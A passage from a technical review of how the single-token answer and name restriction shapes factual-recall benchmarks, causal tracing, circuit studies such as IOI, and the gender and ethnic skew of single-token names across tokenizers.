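- the sentence in which they tested each word, and whether a space came before it
- the slots that had to be one token, and the number of tokens allowed in the others
- the number of candidates before the check and after it, for each model
- whether the prompts begin with a beginning-of-text token, and whether positions count from 0 or 1
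- the exact answer tokens, with their spaces, and the last token of the prompt
- the number of templates, words and prompts in each split, and whether the splits share any words

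## Single-token answers in tests of factual recall

Researchers who test language models for factual knowledge began requiring single-token answers in 2019, three years before the IOI study. Others have since counted the facts this rule excludes and built benchmarks that accept longer answers. Researchers who study where a model stores facts still use a weaker version of the rule, in which the subject of a fact can have any number of tokens but the researcher may score only the first token of the answer.

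### One token per answer in LAMA

LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) is a benchmark that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. It represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and turns it into a sentence with a gap, "Dante was born in ___". A model counts as knowing the fact if it ranks the right word above every other word in a fixed list. The larger version of BERT, which reads the text on both sides of the gap, did best of the six models tested. A mask token marks the gap, and BERT predicts exactly one token for each mask. An answer of three tokens would need three masks, which would also reveal the answer's length to the model.

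Petroni and colleagues kept only single-token objects because generating longer answers requires a search procedure with its own settings, such as how many partial answers to keep at each step, how to correct for length and how strongly to penalize repetition. Poor settings could then lower the score even when the model knows the fact. In 2019 there was also no well-calibrated way to generate longer answers with models like BERT.

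A larger vocabulary contains more wrong words that can outrank the right one. ELMo, an older model in the comparison, had a vocabulary of about 800,000 tokens, while BERT had about 30,000. All six models therefore ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that their vocabularies shared. An object outside this list could not be an answer, even if BERT encoded it as one token.

Petroni and colleagues applied the single-token rule throughout the benchmark. One source was a set of about 60,000 facts from Wikipedia covering five relations. They dropped two of the relations because most of their objects were longer than one token, and the other three supplied 5,527 facts. From a question-answering dataset, they took 305 questions with one-token answers. They also limited a competing question-answering system to one-token answers so that the language models would not have an unfair advantage.

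The largest part, and the one later researchers mostly used, is T-REx. It contains 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database, with at most 1,000 for each of 41 relations. Averaged over these relations, the larger BERT ranked the right object first 32.3% of the time.

The single-token rule applied only to objects, so subjects could be as long as "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti", whose birthplace, Florence, is one of the answers. BERT did slightly better on subjects with more tokens.

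### How many facts the rule removes

Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) tested the single-token rule in *BEAR* on the names of 194 UN member states. It would discard 32% of the names (about 62) for the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters and 27% (about 52) for the version that does not. For example, the first version splits "Togo" into "To" and "go", while the second keeps "togo" whole. For RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT that uses byte-pair encoding, the rule would discard 88% of the names, leaving only about 23.

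The RoBERTa figure depends on whether each name had a space in front of it, which Wiland and colleagues do not say. RoBERTa's tokenizer stores the space inside the token, as GPT-2's does. Their second count, of LAMA's facts, offers a clue. It gives the share of facts that a researcher would have to discard because the answer has several tokens:

| Relation | Example of an answer | XLM-RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
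|---|---|---|---|
| continent of a place | Antarctica | 74.46% | 80.21% |
| kind of thing | city | 28.85% | 67.35% |
| capital of a country | Paris | 45.80% | 89.76% |
| language of a place | English | 30.85% | 45.13% |
| instrument a musician plays | piano | 58.69% | 100.00% |
| country that a city is the capital of | France | 32.05% | 81.62% |
| mean over all relations | | 31.73% | 62.86% |

RoBERTa could lose every fact about musical instruments only if even "piano" and "guitar" took more than one token. This is plausible without a leading space, because lower-case words almost always follow a space in ordinary text, so byte-pair encoding is unlikely to build a token for "piano" alone. It is much less plausible for " piano", which is common mid-sentence. Language names are more often single tokens without the space, since they are always capitalized and so look the same at the start of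 a line. The count was therefore probably made without a space, and the 88% is probably too high for country names inside a prompt. A researcher who wants a figure for GPT-2 should count again with the space included.

XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, does not have this problem, because its tokenizer adds a space to the front of a string, as Llama 2's does. It would still lose almost a third of the facts on average. All of these facts had already passed LAMA's own filter, so these losses are in addition to the ones from that filter in 2019.

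When a test keeps only single-token answers, one common answer can largely determine how many of a relation's facts are discarded. Wiland and colleagues note that "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents, because the data contain many small Antarctic islands. A tokenizer that kept "Antarctica" whole could lose at most 28% of these facts. Both models lose over 74%, so both must split the word. Because the percentage of discarded facts is a poor guide to how many different answers the rule removes, a good report gives both numbers.

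### Benchmarks that accept longer answers

*X-FACTR*, by Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), covers 23 languages and allows answers of any length. For each of 46 relations, the researchers sampled about 1,000 facts from the same Wikidata-based source as LAMA, favouring facts that come up often. Of the 45,684 facts available in English, 26,781 (59%) have an answer that multilingual BERT splits into several tokens. The share is 94% in Greek and 99% in Chinese, where a one-token rule would have left only 210 of 23,142 facts.

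To handle answers longer than one token, Jiang and colleagues ran each prompt with one mask, then two, and so on, up to five masks in English and ten in most other languages. The model filled the masks each time, and they kept the answer with the highest total log probability. With this method, the English version of BERT got 31.21% of one-token answers right but only 5.88% of longer ones, for an overall accuracy of 17.92%.

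Part of this gap comes from the scoring method. When the researchers gave multilingual BERT the correct number of masks, its accuracy rose by 75% on average across languages. A more elaborate search raised its accuracy on longer English answers from 5.57% to 11.06%, but cut its accuracy on one-token answers from 22.40% to 9.29%. For the language the singer Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in, the model predicted "Spanish" with one mask and "his own words" with the more elaborate search. Petroni and colleagues had used only one-token answers to avoid this kind of dependence on settings.

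*Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) translated LAMA into 53 languages, using machine translation for the sentences and public databases for the names. A word that is one token in English may be several in translation. For example, multilingual BERT has a token for "Hamburg" but splits the French "Hambourg" into "Ham" and "bourg". For each relation, the model chooses only among the objects that occur with that relation, which removes most of the search. Each candidate gets as many masks as it has tokens, and its score is the average of their log probabilities.

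On longer answers, the model ranked the right object first 17% of the time with the list and 3% without it. Some of the improvement comes from ruling out answers of the wrong kind. For example, multilingual BERT tends to fill a mask after "was born in" with a year, while the list contains only places. The dataset also inherits LAMA's selection, so answers that LAMA excluded in English, such as "United States", are missing in every other language too.

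In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) tested whether BERT could fill gaps in Wikidata. Nobody knows in advance how long a missing answer is, so they had a practical reason to keep answers of every length. Their dataset, WD-Known, randomly samples up to 100,000 subject-relation pairs for each of LAMA's 41 relations. Of its 3,992,386 facts, 1,892,495 (47%) have answers of more than one token. BERT could not get any of these right because the researchers gave it only one mask.

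BERT's recall of facts can be measured by keeping only its most confident predictions, up to the point where 90% of them are correct. By this measure, the share of capitals of countries it recovered fell from 60% on LAMA to 1% on WD-Known, and the share of makers of products fell from 86% to 3%. For people's native languages, the share fell only from 68% to 61%. Longer answers explain only part of the decline, because WD-Known also includes obscure subjects, whereas every subject in LAMA has a Wikipedia page.

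A follow-up experiment shows the effect of the vocabulary more directly. After further training on such facts, BERT answered "Len" for "Lenovo" and "Xiao" for "Xiaomi", which Veseli and colleagues counted as wrong. When they added up to 2,000 of each relation's objects to the vocabulary before training, the model could produce "Xiaomi" in one step, and the share of facts it recovered about who makes a product rose from zero to 15%.

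BEAR avoids fixing the number of masks by scoring whole sentences. For the question about Uganda's capital, Wiland and colleagues write out "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and the same sentence with Thimphu, Buenos Aires and Bandar Seri Begawan. They add up the log probabilities of the tokens in each sentence and take the sentence with the highest total as the model's answer. In their example, Kampala scores highest at −6.2, and Bandar Seri Begawan, the longest name, comes second at −7.1. The method works for both BERT and GPT-style models, and no fact has to be dropped because of how a tokenizer splits its answer.

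The standard version of BEAR has 7,731 facts in 60 relations, and each relation's possible answers come up equally often. Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models, whose scores ranged from 11.4% for the smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa to 66.9% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Random guessing scores 4.7%. On the relations that BEAR and LAMA share, the models did worse on BEAR's facts even when both datasets were scored the same way. Wiland and colleagues attribute this to the balanced answers and to the removal of subjects that give the answer away, such as "Apple Watch" for a product made by Apple. The lower scores therefore don't measure the difficulty of long answers.

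Writing out every candidate takes computing time. Testing a model with 6.7 billion parameters on the larger version of BEAR, which has 40,916 facts, took about 14 hours on one high-end graphics card. Running many interventions on each fact, as a circuit study does, would multiply that time.

### Locating a fact inside a model

A benchmark needs only a score for each answer. To find out where a model stores a fact, researchers also have to change its activations, so the length of the subject matters as well. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, dealt with long subjects by a method called causal tracing. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

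1. In the clean run, they save all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of every token in "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one saved activation, and measure how much of the probability returns.

Causal tracing is activation patching with noise in place of a second prompt, so it doesn't require another subject with the same number of tokens. To average over prompts whose subjects differ in length, Meng and colleagues compared positions by role, such as the last token of the subject or of the prompt.

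The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and little came from attention.

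Meng and colleagues used this result to edit facts. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the activation at the subject's last token leads to a new object, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. To test it, they built CounterFact, a dataset of false statements of this kind that would not have been in the model's training data.

Objects are harder to handle than subjects. Causal tracing measures the probability that the model assigns to the object as the next token. If the object is longer than one token, the researcher has to exclude the fact, score only the object's first token, or run the model further. The editing step is less restrictive because it maximizes the probability of the new object given the prompt, which researchers can compute for a string of any length.

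CounterFact pairs are convenient for circuit studies because each has a true and a false answer. If both answers are single tokens, such as " Seattle" and " Paris", researchers can compare them using the difference between their logits.

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, state their choice explicitly: they count only the first token of the object. They asked whether a simple formula could replace the model's own computation of a fact. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they take the vector **s** that the model holds at the last token of the subject (say, Miles Davis) in a middle layer. They then compute

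LRE(**s**) = β*W***s** + *b*

where *W* is a matrix, *b* is a vector and β is a number that corrects the scale. LRE stands for linear relational embedding. They estimate *W* and *b* from eight examples of the relation, and the result should be close to the vector from which the model predicts "trumpet".

The researchers ran two tests on 47 relations. In the first, they checked whether the formula gave the same top token as the full model. They call this property faithfulness, but it is different from the faithfulness of a circuit. In the second, they used the formula in reverse to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". Almost half of the relations scored above 60% on the first test in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

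Scoring only the first token makes the first test easier to pass, because the model and the formula can agree on that token and differ on the rest of the answer. Scoring whole answers could lower the scores but not raise them, so the negative results are more reliable than the positive ones. For example, the formula did poorly at naming the heads of companies, even though the right first name would often have been enough.

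Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how a fact reaches the end of the prompt. In their account, the model first adds related information to its representation of the subject. Information about the relation then moves to the last position, which extracts the right attribute from the subject, usually through attention heads. Many of these heads store subject-attribute pairs in their weights.

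This mechanism covers the whole answer only if the answer is one token long. If the answer is "New Delhi", the heads that matter at the last position of the prompt are the ones that help predict " New". An experiment at that position cannot show how the model then predicts " Delhi".

### Answers that begin with the same token

Requiring one-token answers prevents first-token collisions, in which two different answers begin with the same token. These collisions can occur when a researcher allows longer answers and scores only the first token. GPT-2's tokenizer never joins two words into one token, so "New York" and "New Delhi" each have at least two tokens, and both begin with " New".

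A collision, in which two answers share a first token, affects each kind of measurement differently. A researcher who counts correct first tokens would score a model as correct even if it would name New York as the capital of India. The logit difference between New Delhi and New York is zero whatever happens inside the model, because both answers are measured by the same logit. A patching experiment on this pair would therefore find no effect at any head, and averaging the pair with others would make every head look less important. In an editing experiment, an edit meant to change the answer from New York to New Delhi would seem to have succeeded before it was made.

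Collisions also distort comparisons with answers that do not collide. Suppose a model is asked where a company has its headquarters, and it gives " New" a probability of 0.30 and " London" 0.25. If " York" follows " New" with a probability of 0.7, the whole answer "New York" has a probability of 0.21, which is lower than London's. Comparing only the first tokens would still rank New York above London, because the probability of " New" also includes New Delhi, New Orleans and every other continuation.

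Hernandez and colleagues discuss this limitation in an appendix, along with a related one for years. LLaMA's tokenizer splits a year into digits, so the answer "1796" for John Adams's election as president begins with "1", as does the answer for every American president elected before 2000. A formula that always gave "1" would get nearly the whole relation right without encoding any information about the person. GPT-2 encodes 1796 as "17" and "96", so its first token gives the century. The relation is therefore a harder test for GPT-2 than for LLaMA, and a difference in their scores may only reflect their tokenizers.

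The opposite error, marking a correct answer wrong, occurs when one answer has several names. *X-FACTR* accepts any alias listed in Wikidata, so "America" and "the US" both count as correct. Their first tokens differ, so a researcher who scores only the first token of one name would mark the other wrong. If the scored name is "the US", its first token is " the", which could begin many other answers.

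A researcher can find collisions before running the model. For each relation, the script encodes every answer with its leading space, takes the first token and counts how many answers share it. There are then several remedies:

- Choose a wrong answer that begins with a different token from the right one, which is enough for a logit difference.
- Drop all but one of the answers that share a first token, which is necessary when the model has to choose among all of them.
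- Add the shared token to the prompt, as the greater-than study did with "17". "The capital of India is New" leaves " Delhi" to compete with " York", although the prompt now gives away part of the answer.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

These methods are still in use. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes causal tracing as a central framework for interpretability and for editing what models know, and *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) continues the work on linear formulas. Neither method requires a particular way of scoring answers. In causal tracing, the researcher can record the probability of a single token, of the first of several tokens or of the whole answer without changing the noise or the restored activations.

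The choice of method therefore does not determine a single scoring convention. A reader has to check in each paper whether the dataset excluded longer answers, whether a correct first token was enough, and how many answers to the same question began with the same token.

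## Which names the filter keeps and removes

A tokenizer usually has a token for a name only if the name was common in the text used to build its vocabulary. A list of single-token names is therefore skewed towards names that appear often in writing, which also skews it by gender and ethnicity.

### How many names are one token

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, encoded 497,583 first names with the tokenizers of 12 current language models. Most of the names came from Florida's voter register and the rest from state records of baby names. Only 23,095 names (4.6%) were one token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 (0.8%) were one token in all 12. Most of the names are rare, so these percentages understate the share of people who have a single-token name. In a sample of 7,469 more common names, about 35% were one token in at least one tokenizer and about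 6% were one token in all 12.

In these totals, a name counts as one token if any of eight written forms is one token. The forms differ in their capital letters and in whether a space comes first. An IOI prompt needs one particular form, capitalized and with a leading space, as in " Mary". Nayeem and Rafiei also counted that form separately. Some of the 12 models share a tokenizer, which leaves eight different ones:

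| Tokenizer | Single-token names, any form | Single-token names, capitalized after a space |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 20,020 | 14,528 |
| Gemma 3 | 16,371 | 10,108 |
| GPT-5 | 13,575 | 6,769 |
| Ministral 3 | 11,357 | 6,439 |
| Llama 3.1 | 9,131 | 5,148 |
| Qwen3 | 8,716 | 5,059 |
| GPT-4 | 8,685 | 5,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4,998 | 0 |

For the first seven tokenizers, between a quarter and a half of the names drop out when only the form in an IOI prompt counts. The zero for DeepSeek probably comes from how the software handles the space, since otherwise not even " John" would be one token. If so, the figure of 4,052 is too low, because a name has to be one token in DeepSeek's tokenizer to count as one token in all 12. Nayeem and Rafiei found 7,460 names that are one token in each of seven other model families.

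GPT-2 is not among the 12 models. Its vocabulary is about half the size of GPT-4's, so it probably has fewer names in the form that IOI needs than GPT-4, which has 5,051.

### Differences by gender and ethnicity

Florida's voter register records gender and race or ethnicity, so Nayeem and Rafiei could calculate the makeup of each name's bearers. For the sample of 7,469, they kept names with a count of at least 100 whose bearers were at least 70% one gender and at least 70% one racial or ethnic group. A person may therefore not belong to the group assigned to their name. "Black" and "White" exclude Hispanic people, and "Asian" includes Pacific Islanders.

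| Group of names | Names in the sample | One token in at least one tokenizer | One token in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Asian men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Asian women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

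White men's names were more than five times as likely as Black women's names to be a single token in at least one of the 12 tokenizers, and more than ten times as likely to be a single token in all 12. In every tokenizer, men's names were more often single tokens than women's, and White names more often than Black or Hispanic names.

These differences carry over to any list that several models share. Judging from the last column of the table, about 450 names in the sample are one token in all 12 tokenizers. About 214 of them are White men's names and 12 are Black women's names. A random draw of 100 from the 450 would contain, on average, about 47 White men's names and three Black women's names, although White men's names make up 19% of the full sample and Black women's names 12%.

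### What frequency and length account for

Some of these gaps arise because names differ in frequency and length. Common names are more likely to be single tokens, and long names are less likely because they usually need more merges. Nayeem and Rafiei used logistic regression to estimate adjusted odds ratios, which measure how much each property matters when the others are equal.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 25% means odds of one third. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. An adjusted odds ratio compares names that are alike in the other properties, here frequency, length, and gender or ethnicity.

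The odds of being one token in at least one tokenizer were 3.36 times as high for men's names as for comparable women's names. If a woman's name has a 25% chance of being one token, a comparable man's name has a 53% chance, which is about twice as high, not 3.36 times. Compared with White names, the odds were 0.42 times as high for Black names, 0.47 times for Hispanic names and 1.55 times for Asian names. If a White name has a 50% chance, a comparable Black name has a chance of about 30%.

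Frequency and length had effects of a similar size. A one-standard-deviation increase in log frequency multiplied the odds by 2.94, and a one-standard-deviation increase in length multiplied them by 0.51.

In at least one tokenizer, 17.6% of Black names and 47.2% of White names were one token, an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.24. Adjusting for the other properties moves the ratio closer to 1, to 0.42, so they explain part of the gap. For men's and women's names, adjusting moves the ratio further from 1, from 2.87 to 3.36, so there is no sign that frequency or length explains that gap.

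However, frequency here means how many people have a name, whereas a tokenizer's vocabulary depends on how often the name appears in text. The two can differ a lot, because text about politics, sport and history mentions men more often than women, and a name that is rare in Florida may be common in text from elsewhere. An and Rudinger cite Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan, who found that White men's names occur most often in language models' training text. The adjusted gaps therefore don't prove that tokenizers favour some names over others that are equally common in text.

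### Matched pairs inside three models

A tokenizer can use different numbers of tokens for names that seem equivalent to a reader. For example, it may encode "Emily" as one token and split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". In a second experiment, Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether models process such names differently. They built 200 pairs of names for Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B. One name in each pair was a single token in all three models, and the other took two or three tokens. Both names in a pair came from the same group in the table. From each of the eight groups, the researchers chose the 25 pairs whose names were closest in frequency, length and a few other properties.

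Each model read a short description of an applicant for a fellowship, an internship or a loan, or of a patient who might need urgent attention. The prompt ended with "In one adjective, Emily seems", and the researchers changed only the name. They converted the model's middle-layer activations into probabilities for a short list of adjectives, rather than recording the adjective it would produce, and used a weighted sum of these probabilities as the score. For the fellowship, "excellent" had a weight of +5.00, "promising" +0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For the patient, words such as "worried" had positive weights, so a higher score meant more concern. The adjectives also had to be single tokens in all three models, so the study itself depends on the single-token rule.

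Nayeem and Rafiei used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and the layer, and measured the results on the other half. The table gives the score of the single-token names minus the score of the split names:

| Model | Fellowship | Internship | Patient | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.366 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
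| Average | 0.131 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.051 |

The averages favour single-token names in all four settings and are positive in each of the eight groups. But almost all of the effect comes from Qwen. Llama's gaps are consistent but small, and Ministral's are close to zero.

The gaps also depend on where in the model the researchers measured them. At the models' final output, the fellowship gap was close to zero, the internship and patient gaps reversed, with split names scoring higher, and only the loan gap remained positive. When the researchers extended the experiment to eight models, with a new choice of layer and adjectives, 23 of 32 gaps were positive. Qwen's loan gap fell from 0.154 to −0.070, which was not clearly different from zero. These results are decent evidence that some models process single-token and split names differently, but weak evidence that single-token names have a general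 advantage.

Nayeem and Rafiei also tested whether such differences could affect a decision. They gave each model two candidates with the same description and shifted its activations at the two names in opposite directions, one towards the favourable adjectives and the other away. The model's choice between the candidates shifted as expected for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama and for 195 in Ministral, so later layers use this information. But the researchers chose the size of the shift, so the test doesn't show that the natural difference between "Emily" and "Emilee" is large enough to change a choice.

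The paper does not claim that tokenization causes the gaps, because the frequency of each name in the models' training data was not observable. The single-token name in a pair probably occurred more often than its partner, since tokenizers tend to give frequent names their own tokens. The model may therefore have learned more about it.

### The earlier study of BERT and GPT-2

In 2023, An and Rudinger tried to separate the effect of tokenization from that of demographics. They sorted 5,748 names from US voter files into 24 groups by race or ethnicity (four categories), gender (two) and number of tokens (one, two or three). They took up to 30 names from each group, which gave 686 names for BERT.

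The test used multiple-choice questions about social situations, each with one right and two wrong answers. An and Rudinger put different names into the same question and recorded which wrong answers the model chose. For example, when the name was Nichelle, BERT chose a wrong answer containing the word "violent" in 183 of 5,457 cases. They calculated this rate for 736 words, which gave each name a profile of 736 numbers.

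They then tested whether these profiles could distinguish two groups of names. They averaged three random profiles from each group to get its centre and assigned every name to the nearer centre, which would be right about half the time if the model treated both groups alike. To test whether a property mattered, they compared groups that differed only in that property. For BERT, almost all comparisons gave an accuracy close to 100%. Single-token Black women's names were perfectly separable from single-token White women's names, so race mattered even when the number of tokens was the same. The number of tokens also mattered among names of the same race and gender. However, single-token Asian men's and women's names were indistinguishable.

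An and Rudinger did not hold name frequency constant. In their counts from Wikipedia and a collection of books, single-token names were more frequent on average than multi-token ones, so an apparent effect of tokenization could be an effect of frequency, as in the later study. This is less of a concern for their comparison of two-token and three-token names, which had similar frequencies.

The GPT-2 results went in the same direction but were weaker. An and Rudinger suggest the main reason may be the tokenizer, since BERT and GPT-2 split some names differently, such as "Nancy". They also mention differences in training methods and text, but did not test any of these explanations. Small groups may also have contributed. The GPT-2 analysis had only 608 names, and in the two smallest groups, the three profiles used to compute a centre made up at least a third of the names.

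The groups were small because GPT-2 has few single-token names for some populations. There were at least 30 such names for White men and 30 for White women, but only 24 for Black men, 12 for Black women, 23 for Asian men, 10 for Asian women, 9 for Hispanic men and 8 for Hispanic women. An and Rudinger attribute the relatively high share of single-token Asian names to their short length, which averages 4.40 letters, compared with 6.48 for Black names and 6.41 for Hispanic names.

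A balanced list drawn from these names could have at most 64, eight from each of the eight groups, because the filter keeps only eight Hispanic women's names. The limit for IOI prompts is probably higher, because An and Rudinger seem to have encoded the names without a leading space. But the count suggests that a researcher who wants a balanced list for GPT-2 has few names to choose from.

### The 100 names in the IOI dataset

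Wang and colleagues don't mention trying to balance their list of 100 English first names by gender or ethnicity. The list includes Lisa, Katie and Alicia, which also appear in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm's analysis of the names on which GPT-2 small gets the task wrong.

Choosing English names for this list excluded most names from other languages, even if GPT-2 encodes them as one token. The single-token rule then excluded English names that are rare or unusually spelled, such as Emilee if GPT-2 also splits it. The choice of English names probably affected the list more than the tokenizer did, because GPT-2 very likely has many more than 100 single-token names.

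The names are in the released code, so anyone who reuses the dataset can check which kinds of names the filter kept by looking up each name's likely gender, main racial or ethnic group and frequency in voter or baby-name records. The same check is useful for the 166 names that Mueller and colleagues tested with four tokenizers, because Nayeem and Rafiei's figures suggest that each additional tokenizer makes a list less diverse. In Nayeem and Rafiei's sample, White names make up about 63% of the names that are one token in at least one tokenizer, and about 70% of those that are one token in all 12.

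### What a claim about "names" can cover

A circuit study on such a list supports claims only about common English first names that the model reads as one token. This excludes double names such as "Mary Ann", which take at least two tokens in GPT-2. Nayeem and Rafiei removed almost 37,000 names of more than one word before counting.

For a claim that certain heads copy whichever name occurs only once, the gender or ethnicity of the names matters only if the model treats the groups differently. An and Rudinger found such differences even between names of the same token length, so this is worth checking. A researcher can check by reporting the logit difference separately for each group, as long as each group has enough names.

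Claims that compare groups of people are harder to support. By Nayeem and Rafiei's figures, a study that uses single-token names to test whether a model treats Black women and White men differently would leave out at least 88% of Black women's names but could keep up to 65% of White men's. The Black women's names that remain are probably the most common in text, and the model may treat them differently from the rest. If the study found no difference, that result might not hold for the names it left out.

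Nayeem and Rafiei recommend checking how the model under study tokenizes each name, then either balancing the groups by token count or reporting results separately for single-token and split names. A circuit study that uses only single-token names is automatically balanced by token count, but it can't compare single-token names with split names.

Claims about several models need another caution, because a shared list of single-token names ensures that each name takes one position in every model, but the models can still represent it differently. Nayeem and Rafiei compared 17 models on the 7,460 names that all of them encode as one token. They scored how similarly pairs of models arrange the names' input vectors relative to each other, with 1 meaning the same arrangement. The average was 0.694 for models of the same family and 0.544 for models of different families.

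## What the filter can hide in circuit findings

A circuit found with single-token names may lack components that the model needs for longer names. It may also fail on new prompts because a templated dataset has only a few sentence patterns and short word lists. To separate the effect of the token filter from that of the template, a researcher has to vary the number of tokens in a word while keeping the sentence fixed, and separately vary the sentence while keeping single-token words. Most published tests of how far a circuit generalizes change the sentence, so they provide little evidence about the filter.

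### How a model reassembles a split word

When a tokenizer splits a word, the model has to combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word, a step called detokenization. In GPT-style models, no position has access to later tokens, so the model can't be sure of the whole word before its last token. After "Space", for example, the text could continue with "Needle" or "Jam".

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this step in Meta's Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a nearby token from the activation at one position in one layer. Each probe's target was the token at that position, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens.

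Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama-2-7b. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply at the last token of a subject, such as " Wars" in "Star Wars", but not at " Star". They found the same pattern at the last token of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern", for example, into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

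They interpret the drop as a trace of the model replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole. The evidence is indirect, because a probe that can't detect the pieces doesn't show what replaced them. They also used the drop to list the multi-token units each model seems to recognize. For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered from Wikipedia were multi-token words or named entities, but for Llama-3-8b only 5% were. They suggest that Llama-3-8b's units tend to be longer phrases because its vocabulary is four times as large.

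Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tried to recover a multi-token word from the activation at its last token. They inserted that activation into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, in place of the word itself. With activations from layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B wrote out the right word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's activation worked. The model may not form a single representation of those words, or the method may fail to extract it.

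Kaplan and colleagues also compared attention at the last token of a multi-token word with attention at a single-token word. The last token attended more to the tokens just before it, which are pieces of the same word, in layers 1 and 2 and less in later layers. For 85% of the words they examined, a feed-forward layer added the word's meaning to the activation before the whole word could be read from it.

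In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that Llama2-7B normally reads as one token and split them into two. They then measured how similar the activation at the last piece, near the end of the model, was to the activation for the unsplit word, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity was 0.91 when "poor" was split into " po" and "or", but only 0.48 when "error" was split into " err" and "or".

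"Poor" and "error" both end in the token "or", so any difference at that token must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output in layer 1 (counting from 0) at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Over 6,409 such pairs, the patch closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a successful reconstruction of the other word. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", it closed 1%, while patching the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last piece.

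A control experiment by Busigin and Pinter shows that single-token prompts use little of this assembly process. They applied the layer-1 attention patch to ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", which need no assembly. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap, against 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Words with more tokens needed more layers, with two-token words reaching 80% of the gap by layer 2 and six-token words by layer 6. The middle tokens helped pass along information about the first.

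All three studies concern the number of tokens in a word, so they are relevant to the filter but not the template. None measures a circuit for a task like IOI. Busigin and Pinter's method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it excludes the same names that circuit datasets do. Their results don't show whether names that the tokenizer always splits go through the same two stages.

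### The timing in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 has attention heads that seem suited to joining the pieces of a name. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) calculated from the model's weights alone which pairs of tokens the heads in its first layer favour. For the piece "tarian", head 4 gave its highest score to "Liber". For " Jackson", head 7's top three were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". They also found that the layer favours nearby tokens, whatever they are. In "Mary and John", each name is a single token, so these heads have little to join. But the weights only show where a head would tend to attend, and later layers may not use the result.

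Busigin and Pinter found that the number of layers needed depends on how a model encodes position. Models with rotary encoding, which lets attention use the distance between two tokens directly, needed 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, needed 5 to 10. GPT-2 small is outside the range they tested, because its activation vectors have 768 numbers and the smallest they tested have 1,024.

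If GPT-2 small also needed 5 to 10 layers for detokenization, a long name would still be forming while the IOI circuit was using it. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) places the Previous Token Heads in layers 2 to 4, the Induction Heads in layers 5 and 6, the S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8, and the Name Mover Heads in layer 9. But as a share of depth, detokenization took the first 6–30% of the layers in Busigin and Pinter's models, which would be at most the first four of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. On that estimate, the name would be formed before most of the circuit used it.

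### A two-token name in the IOI circuit

There seems to be no published test of the IOI circuit on multi-token names, although a small one could easily have been missed. Later work tends to keep the restriction to single-token names. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), for example, describes the task that way. The following is therefore inferred from what the heads do with single-token names, and an experiment could contradict it.

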